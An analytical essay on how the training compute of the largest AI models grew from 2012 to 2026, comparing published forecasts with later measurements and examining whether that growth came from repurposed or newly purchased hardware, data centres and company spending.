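OpenAI put the world's yearly hardware budget at a trillion dollars. Counting from May 2018, when OpenAI published its analysis, a single training run would have needed that much hardware some time between autumn 2023 and mid-2025. Cheaper chips would delay that date by less than two years, and a starting cost of $1 million instead of $5 million by less than one year.

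### Forecasts from 2018 and 2019

OpenAI still thought the trend could last several more years. Besides the inference chips that companies could move to training, it pointed to the many start-ups designing AI chips, some of which promised large gains in efficiency within one or two years. It also noted that exponential trends in computing had often lasted a long time. It granted that cost would eventually limit the number of chips per run and that physics would limit the efficiency of each chip. It concluded only that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

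Carey quotes a bolder prediction from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, who told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected five more years of this growth using only proven kinds of hardware. Tenfold growth each year for five years would have raised the cost from $5 million to between $28 billion and $500 billion, depending on how fast chips became cheaper.

In July 2018, Carey estimated how long anyone could afford to continue the trend. He started from a cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including trial runs, and assumed that the price of compute would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years. He set a spending ceiling of $20 billion for private companies, about what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. For the US government he set it at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, because the Manhattan Project had cost about that share at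 its peak. On these figures, companies could keep up with the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for 5 to 6. (Correcting a small error in how Carey combined the two growth rates shortens each period by less than half a year.) New hardware that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, so his overall range was 3.5 to 10 years.

Carey meant these as upper bounds. He noted that the trend could end earlier, for instance if AI research proved less economically useful than people expected.

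Garfinkel pointed out in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2018) that OpenAI's figures didn't change how much progress AI had made, although many people took them as a sign that very capable systems would arrive sooner than they had thought. If compute had grown faster than people realized, then a given increase in compute had produced less progress than they thought. For example, someone who assumed that compute had followed Moore's law from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero would have credited the progress of those years to a sevenfold increase, or about 2.8 doublings. The actual increase was about 18 doublings, so each doubling produced less than a sixth as much progress as that person would have assumed.

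He added that such fast growth was also harder to sustain, so progress would probably slow fairly soon, and people would be underwhelmed by how far AI had come by then. He considered this the default interpretation because people in other fields, such as drug development, usually treat fast-rising research spending as a bad sign for future progress.

*On AI and Compute* (2019), a reply to Carey and Garfinkel, frames the disagreement with a rough equation, capability = compute × algorithms. If compute is higher than expected, then either the algorithms are worse than expected or the systems are more capable than expected. Garfinkel's reading, the first of these, requires people to have judged capability fairly accurately beforehand, which the reply argues is doubtful. It accepts his view that the growth couldn't last, and estimates that companies the size of Google could sustain it for about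 2.5 more years from March 2019. It also estimates that a project on the trend line in late 2019 would cost roughly $700 million, but notes that nobody had good data on whether recent projects were still following the trend.

### Lohn and Musser's three limits

In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser predicted that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already. They expected it to reach limits on cost, chip supply, and the number of chips engineers could manage in one training run. Their report, *AI and Compute*, was published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and has the same main title as OpenAI's post.

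They estimated costs from the price of renting Google's TPUs, about $450 per petaflop/s-day at full speed. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, or $1.65 million at that price. They considered $4.6 million more realistic, because no run reaches full speed. A run that kept up with the trend would have used over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, at a cost of more than $450 million. If the trend continued, one run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson, about $13 billion, by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP by May 2027.

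Lohn and Musser's estimate of chip supply is the exhaustion argument with f equal to 1. They estimated that about 35 million accelerators (GPUs, TPUs and similar chips) went into data centres each year and that each lasted three years. On the trend line, a run starting at the end of 2022 would have needed every accelerator in every data centre for three years. The 35 million is almost certainly too high, because they assumed that data centres' share of Nvidia's chips matched their share of its revenue, although data-centre chips cost more than gaming cards. But compute on this trend grows more than tenfold a year, so even a tenfold error moves the date by only about a year.

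The third limit was engineering. Data parallelism alone no longer worked for the biggest models, because a full copy didn't fit on one chip. For Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters, Nvidia and Microsoft spread each copy over 280 GPUs. They divided the layers among 35 servers, and the eight GPUs in each server shared the work of each layer. They also ran eight such copies at once on different data. The chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and Lohn and Musser thought managing this traffic was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. They cited experts who questioned whether engineers could spread models like GPT-3 over many more chips.

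The slowdown that Lohn and Musser predicted had probably begun before 2020. They write that the 3.4-month doubling continued more or less uninterrupted until GPT-3, but their own figures don't support this. They say that GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which came out less than eight years earlier, and that works out to a doubling about every 4.8 months. They also calculate that a model on the trend line would have used 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 came out, more than five times what GPT-3 used.

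### Measuring the growth again

Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, had already concluded that the trend ended around the time OpenAI described it. The compute of the largest known run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Returning to the trend would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

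This conclusion was sensitive to the estimate for a single system, AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II. An earlier estimate gave AlphaStar 2.4 × 10^24 operations, enough to put it roughly on the trend. It assumed that DeepMind had trained 600 versions of the program, each for 14 days on 16 TPUs. Lyzhov used a later paper, which indicated 12 versions, each trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs, and arrived at about 2 × 10^23. A commenter then argued that the figure should be 6 × 10^22, one-fortieth of the first estimate, because Lyzhov had confused single TPU chips with boards that hold several.

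Sevilla and colleagues used a much larger set of systems and found a doubling time of 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022. At that rate, compute grows 4.3 times a year, compared with 11.5 times a year at OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months. Over ten years, the faster rate produces about 19,000 times as much growth as the slower one.

To find out why the results differed, they split their data by date and by size:

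| Period | Systems | Number | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2017 | all | 31 | 3.7 | 9.5× |
| 2012 to 2017 | without the very large ones | 24 | 4.5 | 6.3× |
| 2017 to 2022 | all | 62 | 4.5 | 6.3× |
| 2017 to 2022 | without the very large ones | 47 | 4.2 | 7.2× |
| 2017 to 2022 | only the very large ones | 15 | 8.7 | 2.6× |
| 2012 to 2022 | all | 93 | 5.7 | 4.3× |

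As the first row shows, OpenAI's choice of systems made little difference. The choice of period matters much more. Compute doubled every 3.7 months in the first half of the decade and every 4.5 months in the second, but every 5.7 months over the whole decade, which is slower than either half. This is because the two fitted lines don't meet. The line for the first half ends at about 10^21 operations in December 2017, and the line for the second half starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. AlphaGo Zero and the other very large systems of those years raise the end of the first line. A single line fitted to the whole decade is flatter because it includes the drop between the two halves.

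This is why Sevilla and colleagues prefer to treat the very large systems as a separate group. On this view, the training compute of ordinary systems kept doubling every four to five months throughout, and OpenAI found faster growth because most of its early systems were ordinary and its last ones were very large. But the groups are small, and the 95% interval for the doubling time of ordinary systems before 2018 is 3.2 to 7.8 months, so their growth could have changed considerably without showing up in the data.

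In 2024, with three times as many compute estimates, Epoch AI put growth at four- to fivefold a year. Training compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. For frontier models, those among the ten largest when released, it grew 6.9-fold a year until June 2020, but growth slowed around 2018 and was about 4.2-fold a year afterwards. The slowdown figures exclude AlphaGo Zero and the closely related AlphaGo Master. Including them lowers growth after the slowdown to 3.3-fold a year, because it raises the starting point.

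### How the forecasts fared

Epoch AI checked its growth rates by starting from GPT-3, with 3 × 10^23 operations in May 2020, and projecting forward to the release dates of two later language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The table adds the same calculation for Moore's law and for tenfold growth:

| Growth after GPT-3 | March 2023 (GPT-4) | December 2023 (Gemini Ultra) |
|---|---|---|
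| Doubling every two years | 8 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^24 |
| 4× a year | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 5× a year | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 10× a year | 2 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^27 |
| Epoch AI's estimate for the model | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

GPT-4 used about 25 times as much compute as Moore's law would have given, and about a tenth of what tenfold annual growth would have given. Its compute was close to what four- and fivefold annual growth would have given, but that comparison is partly circular because Epoch AI calculated those rates from data that included these models. Data from before GPT-3 gives a, range of 3.2 to 6.9 times a year, which would put GPT-4 between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 operations. The actual figure is within that range, but the range is too wide to be much help in planning.

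Brockman's forecast was wrong. Tenfold growth each year for five years would have multiplied compute by 100,000, but by mid-2023 the largest run with a published estimate, GPT-4, had used only about 125 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

Carey was right that tenfold growth would end within ten years, but his calculation doesn't explain why it ended. It ended almost immediately, when the largest runs cost tens of millions of dollars at most, far below his $20 billion ceiling for companies.

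Garfinkel was also right about the slowdown. His expectation that people would be underwhelmed looks much less accurate, because Epoch AI credits larger models with about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 and describes the gains as large.

Lohn and Musser were also right that the 3.4-month doubling couldn't last, but they went further and argued that future progress would have to rely much more on better algorithms and less on scale. They estimated that a GPT-4 100 times the size of GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days. The GPT-4 that OpenAI released fourteen months after their report used about half that much compute. If the run lasted three months at the speed Lohn and Musser assumed for each GPU, it took about 16,000 GPUs. Engineers had evidently found ways to manage the traffic between chips at that scale. CSET's *Summary of Scaling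 AI*, which condenses a follow-up report Lohn published in December 2023, describes the largest models' compute as still growing, but more slowly.

Slower growth also makes a reserve last longer. If compute grows fourfold a year and chip prices stay within the same range as before, the value of the hardware used takes four to seven years to rise from $5 million to $1 billion, and 10 to 15 years to reach $1 trillion. Later forecasts accordingly gave later dates for the end of the growth. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning* projects that, if costs stay on trend, a single run will cost $233 billion in 2032, close to Carey's ceiling for a government. The author's best guess, which allows for slower growth in costs, is 2040. The think tank CNAS (2024) considers a slowdown in the 2030s.

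### Which reserve could have run out

Epoch AI offers a version of the reserve argument as one plausible reason for the slowdown around 2018, though it isn't confident in this explanation. It suggests that machine-learning experiments until then were small compared with the compute available, so developers could scale up quickly on small but growing GPU clusters. Beyond about 10^22 operations, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to get.

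If it is right, the reserve was much smaller than the world's stock of chips. Lyzhov assumes that a V100, a server GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2017, sustains about 33 teraflop/s in training. About 120 of them could perform 10^22 operations in a month. That is a tiny fraction of the accelerators that data centres bought each year, even if Lohn and Musser's figure of 35 million is a hundred times too high. But developers could have run short of clusters of GPUs with fast connections that a single team could book for weeks.

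Companies don't seem to have reached the limit of what they could pay either. Sevilla and colleagues collect rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. By these estimates, the best-known large runs became cheaper during the slowdown. Companies may still have had firm budgets. For example, Microsoft had given OpenAI $500 million in cloud credits, and if those had to pay for all of OpenAI's experiments, one run could have used only part of them.

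The clearest sign that spare capacity was shrinking comes from cloud providers. Sevilla and colleagues quote an analyst who said in 2021 that these providers used to have GPUs "just sitting there", but that customers now had to queue for them. AI using up the spare capacity would explain the queues, but they also coincided with the global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, when GPUs in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times their list price. The shortage came from the rush to buy computers for working at home, as well as from severe weather and trade disputes, so we can't tell from the queues how much of the spare capacity AI had taken. The shortage also began too late to explain a slowdown in 2018.

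Language models went through a similar change later. According to Epoch AI, the compute used for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024. Growth for the largest models slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, when their compute caught up with that of the largest AI systems of any kind. Until then, language researchers could increase their compute faster than the rest of the field because other AI projects had already shown how to build and pay for runs of that size. That fits the idea of a reserve, though much of the hardware was probably AI hardware from the start.

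Even after 2018, training compute grew far faster than chips improved. If price-performance doubled every two years, it accounts for a factor of 1.4 in the 4.2-fold annual growth, which leaves a factor of three. Longer training runs may explain a little of that. The growth rate alone can't show how much of the rest came from new chips and how much from using a larger share of existing ones.

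## 2019 to 2024: from rented and borrowed chips to purchased fleets

To find out what drove the growth after 2018, Epoch AI studied 63 models that were among the ten largest when they came out. It fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the length of the training run and the peak speed of each chip.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
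| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | 41% |
| Duration | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | 27% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74× to 4.62× | |

The shares again use logarithms, so the number of chips accounts for log 1.69 / (log 1.69 + log 1.53 + log 1.41) = 41% of the growth. Multiplying the three factors gives growth of 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.17-fold measured directly. The two differ because developers publish different details about different models, so each trend is based on a different set of models. For the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year.

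The split is fairly uncertain. The number of chips accounts for 30% of the growth if it grew at the low end of the table's range and the other two factors grew at the high end, and 51% in the opposite case. It seems to account for more of the growth among the largest models. Epoch AI puts its share at 48% for models that were in the top five when they came out. Utilization may have risen about 1.1-fold a year, which would account for 7% of the growth, but Epoch AI left it out because only 22 models had an estimate.

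The part of the growth that came from longer training runs needed no additional machines. Run length grew 1.53-fold a year, a rate that would turn a one-week run in 2018 into one of about three months in 2024. A longer run delays the company's model and keeps the chips from other projects, and there are limits to how long a run can usefully last.

Only the added chips could have come from other jobs, so repurposed machines can account for at most 41% of the growth. For the three largest runs examined from 2012 to 2018, the limit was 50% to 70%.

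### Machines that grew with the runs

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* measures the machines instead of the models. It covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, each a group of AI chips on one campus with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. The growth rates come from systems that were among the ten fastest when they started up:

| Growth per year | All owners, 16-bit numbers | Companies only, fastest number format |
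|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2.54× | 3.00× |
| Number of chips | 1.60× | 1.83× |
| Speed per chip | 1.60× | 1.65× |
| Hardware cost | 1.92× | 2.05× |
| Power | 1.95× | 2.16× |

The leading system in early 2019 was Summit, a US government machine for scientific research. It had 27,648 GPUs, cost about $200 million and needed 13 megawatts of power. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 GPUs, cost an estimated $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American households. It was more than 50 times as fast as Summit.

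Training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year, much faster than the 2.5-fold growth in the performance of these machines. Three adjustments close the gap:

1. Companies ran nearly all the large training runs, and their machines grew 2.7-fold a year, faster than those of governments and universities.
2. Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, and developers moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit ones. If one counts each machine's speed in its fastest format, company machines grew 3.0-fold a year.
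3. Runs became about 1.4 times longer each year, and 3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2.

On these figures, the number of chips accounts for 42% of the growth, almost the same as in Epoch AI's analysis. The two estimates are not fully independent, because the figure for longer runs also comes from Epoch AI. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and its coverage is uneven, with nearly half of Meta's capacity included but none of Apple's.

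*Trends in AI Supercomputers* also estimates the computing speed that the largest training runs required, assuming 40% utilization. Throughout the period, the largest company machines had about ten times that speed. Companies also use their machines for experiments, other models and inference, and the company with the largest machine may not have trained the largest model, so the gap doesn't measure idle capacity. But a company that used all of such a machine for one run could have trained a much larger model without buying more hardware.

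For the most part, companies don't seem to have done this. The speed required for the largest runs grew 3.4-fold a year and the machines grew 3.0-fold, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The world's AI computing capacity has grown at a similar rate, 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to Stanford HAI, so the largest run's share of the world's AI hardware has hardly changed. Before 2018, the largest runs' growing share of the world's hardware of all kinds accounted for between half and four fifths of their growth. Since then, they have grown mainly because the AI machines have grown and each run uses them for longer.

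### What the hardware cost

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of a training run from the value its hardware loses during the run. Chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones come out, so a three-month run on hardware worth $100 million costs about $8 million, plus electricity. By this method, training GPT-4 cost $40 million and training Gemini Ultra cost $30 million. The hardware for GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million to buy, twenty times as much as the run.

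After a training run, the owner still has the chips and can use them to train the next model or to serve users. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, may have been trained on the same machine as the original GPT-4, though nobody has confirmed this. A newly bought fleet thus becomes existing hardware for later projects, though it isn't repurposed in the strict sense.

The cost of the largest runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At this rate, one run will cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. In 2024, Dario Amodei, by then head of the AI company Anthropic, said developers would spend close to that on a single run that year. As a check, Cottier and colleagues also priced the runs at cloud rental rates. These estimates were about twice as high on average but grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. They consider the lower estimates more realistic because large developers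 own their machines or rent them under private agreements.

If cost grew 2.4-fold a year while compute grew 4.2-fold, higher spending accounts for about 61% of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI likewise attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending. But the cost of a training run rises whenever the run lasts longer, even if the company buys no new chips.

Purchase prices avoid that problem. Cottier and colleagues find that the price of the hardware behind the largest runs grew 2.5-fold a year, faster than the 1.9-fold in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The two studies probably differ mainly because they cover different years and machines. For company machines alone, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds growth of about 2.1-fold, which is closer. It also compares its 1.9-fold figure with the 2.4-fold growth in the cost of a run, and attributes the difference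 to longer runs and rising staff costs. But the 2.4-fold figure excludes staff costs, and longer runs don't explain why purchase prices also grew faster.

AI chips make up 44% of the cost of an average run. Other server components account for 29%, the connections between servers for 17% and electricity for 9%. A company with thousands of suitable GPUs but slow connections can therefore turn them into a training machine fairly cheaply by upgrading the connections. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the cost of this upgrade at 10% to 20% of the machine's total.

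For four models, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of development, including trial runs and staff. Pay for researchers, engineers and their managers, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of that cost. OpenAI listed 25 contributors for GPT-3 and 284 for GPT-4, an 11-fold increase in less than three years. The compute for the final run rose about 67-fold over the same period, so compute per contributor rose about sixfold. OpenAI may have compiled the two lists differently, but they suggest that its staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, far faster than the field as a whole though more slowly than its compute.

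### The GPUs that Meta bought for Reels

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, already had many GPUs when it began to train large language models. Its head, Mark Zuckerberg, says in a podcast interview with Patel (*Mark Zuckerberg*) that he ordered them because the company had run short of GPUs while trying to catch up with TikTok. Meta's short-video service, Reels, recommends videos from people a user doesn't follow, so Meta's software had to choose from hundreds of millions of posts for each user instead of thousands.

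Zuckerberg decided to order twice as many GPUs as Reels and the ranking of other posts required, to have capacity for something he couldn't yet foresee. He thought it would involve training large models, though probably for recommending content.

The interview leaves out most of the information needed to measure the effect. Zuckerberg doesn't say how many GPUs he ordered or when. Patel suggests in his question that Meta began buying H100s in 2022, and Zuckerberg neither confirms nor corrects this. Patel also mentions 350,000 GPUs, but Zuckerberg says this was the whole fleet Meta expected to have by the end of the year. For its big models, Meta had built two clusters of 22,000 or 24,000 GPUs each, together about 13% of that fleet. Much of the rest trained recommendation models or ran models for users.

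Meta's language model, Llama, may have run on the half of the order that had no set purpose, in which case the GPUs were new AI hardware with no earlier use. If Meta instead took GPUs from Reels, it moved installed machines from one kind of neural network to another. Neither case is repurposing in the strict sense.

According to Meta's engineering blog, the company's first AI clusters had about 4,000 GPUs each and trained recommendation models, usually on 128 GPUs at a time. When Meta started to train large language models in 2022, its engineers raised the number per run to 2,000 and then 4,000 within a few weeks. This was about a 30-fold increase, apparently on clusters Meta already had. At the general growth rate of 4.2-fold a year, training compute takes about two and a half years to rise that much.

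It was hard to keep so many GPUs working together. One slow GPU delays all the others, and a single failure stops the whole run. Meta and its partners eventually cut the rate of interruptions by a factor of about 50. As with the gaming cards of 2012, the hardware was available before people knew how to use it for the job.

Such a jump can happen only once, because afterwards a training run already fills the whole cluster. In late 2023 Meta built the two new clusters. Each had about 24,000 H100s, enough to use all the power in one data-centre building. To build an even larger machine, Meta emptied five data centres that had been in regular use and filled them with 129,000 H100s within months, reusing only the buildings and their power supply.

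### Cryptocurrency miners

Some cryptocurrencies pay people, called miners, to do the calculations that secure their transaction records. Bitcoin miners use chips that can do only bitcoin's calculation, so these chips are useless for AI. Ethereum miners mostly used gaming cards, which can also train neural networks. When Ethereum stopped paying miners on 15 September 2022, they needed another use for their cards.

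Moving a gaming card from cryptocurrency mining to AI is repurposing in the strict sense, and a second example of chips designed for games being used in another market. It is unclear how many cards were moved, but they probably contributed very little to the largest training runs. Mining requires hardly any communication between cards, so miners had no reason to pay for fast connections, and gaming cards have less memory than data-centre GPUs. The cards were better suited to smaller jobs, such as running a finished model or training a small one.

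CoreWeave, a cloud company that started out mining Ethereum, grew by buying new GPUs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that about 175,000 of its 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024 were H100s or the similar H200s. Cottier and colleagues date the H100's release to 21 September 2022, six days after Ethereum mining ended, so none of those chips could have mined it. CoreWeave's mining experience may have helped it run GPUs cheaply and find sites with enough electricity.

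Bitcoin companies have more to offer in sites than in chips, because mining takes a lot of power. Applied Digital, which used to specialise in hosting bitcoin miners, is building a campus for AI in Ellendale, North Dakota, and leasing it to CoreWeave. According to Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers, the plans in mid-2025 were:

| Building | Power | Expected to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 megawatts | late 2025 |
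| Second | 150 megawatts | mid-2026 |
| Third (CoreWeave has an option on it) | 150 megawatts | 2027 |

As planned, the first two buildings together would have nearly as much power as Colossus had in March 2025. Epoch AI estimates from the power supply that they could hold about 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GPUs, or 180,000 with the third building. Because the buildings are new, the company could reuse only any land, grid connections and local experience it already had. The campus can't have contributed to any training run before late 2025.

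### Colossus and the machines built for OpenAI

xAI installed Colossus in a former appliance factory in Memphis, and by its own account had the first 100,000 GPUs running after 122 days. A new data centre usually takes much longer. The factory provided a large building at once, so Colossus is a clear case of reusing an industrial site.

Colossus's computing hardware was new, and by March 2025 the machine probably had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the cost of a data-centre building with its power and cooling at about $10 billion per gigawatt, or $3 billion for a machine of this size, compared with $7 billion for the computing hardware. Using an existing factory can have saved only part of the $3 billion, since xAI still had to install the cooling and electrical equipment, and the main benefit was probably the time saved.

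Five years earlier, Microsoft had announced a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs and 285,000 processor cores, built with OpenAI for OpenAI's exclusive use. Each GPU server had a 400-gigabit-per-second connection, eight times the rated speed of the network cards in Facebook's 2017 servers. According to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Says It's Built a Top-Five Supercomputer in the Cloud for AI*, Microsoft designed and installed it in only six months because it could use the infrastructure and suppliers of its cloud business, Azure.

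OpenAI used this machine through Microsoft's cloud, but no earlier customer had used its GPUs. Microsoft chose the GPUs and the connections between them for training OpenAI's models. Its existing cloud business supplied the surrounding infrastructure, much as the factory did for Colossus.

GPT-3, OpenAI's largest training run of 2020, would have used most of a machine like this. Epoch AI says it trained for two weeks. To perform 3,600 petaflop/s-days in that time, OpenAI would have needed about 7,800 V100s at the speed Lyzhov assumed. The same run would take less than two hours on Colossus.

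### Where the largest models were trained

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* looks for the machines behind the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025. It gives a confirmed or likely machine for nine of them, a possible one for three and none for the other 13. The nine are:

| Models | Machine | Origin of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | Colossus | new GPUs bought for AI |
| GPT-4 | Microsoft's cluster in Iowa | probably new GPUs bought for AI |
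| Llama 3-70B, Llama 3.1-70B, Llama 3.1-405B | probably one of Meta's two clusters of 24,000 GPUs | new GPUs bought for AI |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google's TPUs | AI chips, earlier use unknown |
| Inflection-2, Reka Core | clusters known only from reports of the runs | probably AI hardware from the start |
| Mistral Large | probably Leonardo | a public supercomputer that also serves scientific research |

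Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, is the only one of the nine models that was probably trained on a machine also used substantially for work outside AI. The machine's owners had planned Leonardo for AI as well as scientific simulations, so it was borrowed more than converted. Google may have moved some of Gemini's TPUs from other services, but those services also run neural networks.

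Scientific supercomputers were a large reserve of computing power that AI companies mostly didn't use. In 2019, governments and universities owned about 60% of the AI supercomputer performance in the dataset. Summit alone could have trained GPT-3 in about four days if its GPUs had run at the speed Lyzhov assumed. By 2025 the public share had fallen to about 15% because company machines grew faster, not because companies took over public ones. The leading public machines still grew 1.9-fold a year.

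The age of the chips also suggests that companies relied on new purchases. H100s and H200s provided 77% of the performance of the machines in the dataset whose chips are known. Nobody could have bought either chip before late 2022, so less than a quarter of this capacity can have come from hardware bought in earlier years, whether or not it had first been used for something else. The 77% figure probably overstates these chips' share of the world's capacity, because the dataset includes fewer than 4% of Google's TPUs.

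Machines bought for AI therefore supplied far more of the compute for the largest runs than repurposed ones. The 13 runs whose machines are unknown leave some doubt, but each probably needed thousands of recent GPUs or TPUs with fast connections, and few owners bought such machines for anything except AI. Repurposed hardware, in the strict sense, probably accounts for at most a few percent of the growth in the largest runs after 2018.

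## 2025 and 2026: new construction, longer waits and shifts within company fleets

The companies that train the largest models now rely almost entirely on chips bought for AI, so their growth depends on how long it takes to get more of them. For a small order the wait is negligible. Google's cloud takes bookings as late as six hours to three days before a customer needs the chips, and the big providers rent out hundreds or a few thousand at a time. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how the lead time rises from there:

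| What the company needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | about zero |
| Purchased GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
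| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each sum is how much one AI company has invested in compute by the time it runs into that constraint, not the price of the building or factory.

Build times vary a lot between projects. xAI had Colossus running in 122 days, while Meta expects to finish Hyperion, a site of more than 1.5 gigawatts, four to five years after starting. Large American power plants have usually taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI chose the low end of that range because it thinks AI companies' demand may overcome some of the usual obstacles. Upgrading a chip factory is slow partly because the equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the factory then needs more time to install it and reach a high yield.

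Between the table's first and last rows, investment rises ten-thousandfold and the wait rises from nothing to about four and a half years, or roughly a year for every tenfold increase. This matches Epoch AI's best guess, though near the end of the same analysis Epoch mentions eight months, and possibly only four.

### When longer waits slow growth

A long wait doesn't slow growth by itself. If a company places a bigger order every year and each order takes three years to arrive, it still gets a bigger delivery every year. Growth slows while the wait lengthens, or if the company waits to see what each order earns before placing the next. Epoch AI expected investors to insist on seeing results first, because a single thousandfold expansion would be ruinous if the returns disappointed.

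A simplified calculation shows how large the effect could be. In 2025 OpenAI probably had a little over $15 billion worth of compute, and this stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. Suppose that OpenAI expands in rounds of that size, starts each round only when the previous one is finished, and needs a year for the first. If every tenfold increase adds a year to the wait, a round takes

1 year + log10(stock at the start of the round / $15 billion)

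| Stock of compute | Years needed if every round takes one year | Years needed with lengthening rounds |
|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $73 billion | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| $160 billion | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| $351 billion | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| $773 billion | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| $1 trillion | 5.3 | 9.3 |

By the fifth round, the stock grows only 1.4-fold a year. Counting from mid-2025, OpenAI would reach $1 trillion in late 2030 without the longer waits and in late 2034 with them. These dates are close to Epoch AI's, which are about 2030 and 2035. If each tenfold increase adds only four months, the delay is about 16 months instead of four years.

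### Spending in 2026

Epoch AI expected the slowdown to come soon. So far the two AI companies with the best figures have sped up:

| Compute spending | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | about $50 billion committed |
| Anthropic | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion | about $18.8 billion in nine months |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports collected in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI's spending grew 2.4-fold in 2025 and will triple in 2026 if it spends what it has committed. Anthropic's grew 2.7-fold in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it was 4.3 times as high as a year earlier, going by the increase of $14.4 billion, or 329%, in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). (An S-1 is the document a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public.)

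One year is a short test, because in the calculation above, growth falls only from 2.2-fold to 1.8-fold a year in the second round. But these companies aren't waiting for one round to pay off before they order the next. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute, and only about $70 billion is due within a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Some of the capacity it has reserved will become available between 2028 and 2031. When orders overlap like this, long lead times delay deliveries but don't necessarily slow their growth. Anthropic and its suppliers still face the risk of disappointing returns, which they accepted earlier than Epoch AI expected.

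The cloud companies that own most of the machines are growing more slowly than their AI customers. Their capital spending rose from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI projected over $1 trillion for 2027 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that this spending is growing by about 70% a year. The spending was on course to exceed the companies' operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth would depend more on borrowing and other outside funding. In August, Epoch AI nevertheless argued in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute.

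The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth has since shown signs of slowing further, but these signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### What Anthropic did when it ran short

Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand for its Claude models exceeded that capacity in the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5 billion of extra capacity at short notice, at significantly higher prices than it pays under its long-term agreements. Hourly GPU rental prices had already risen by about 30% across the industry by May.

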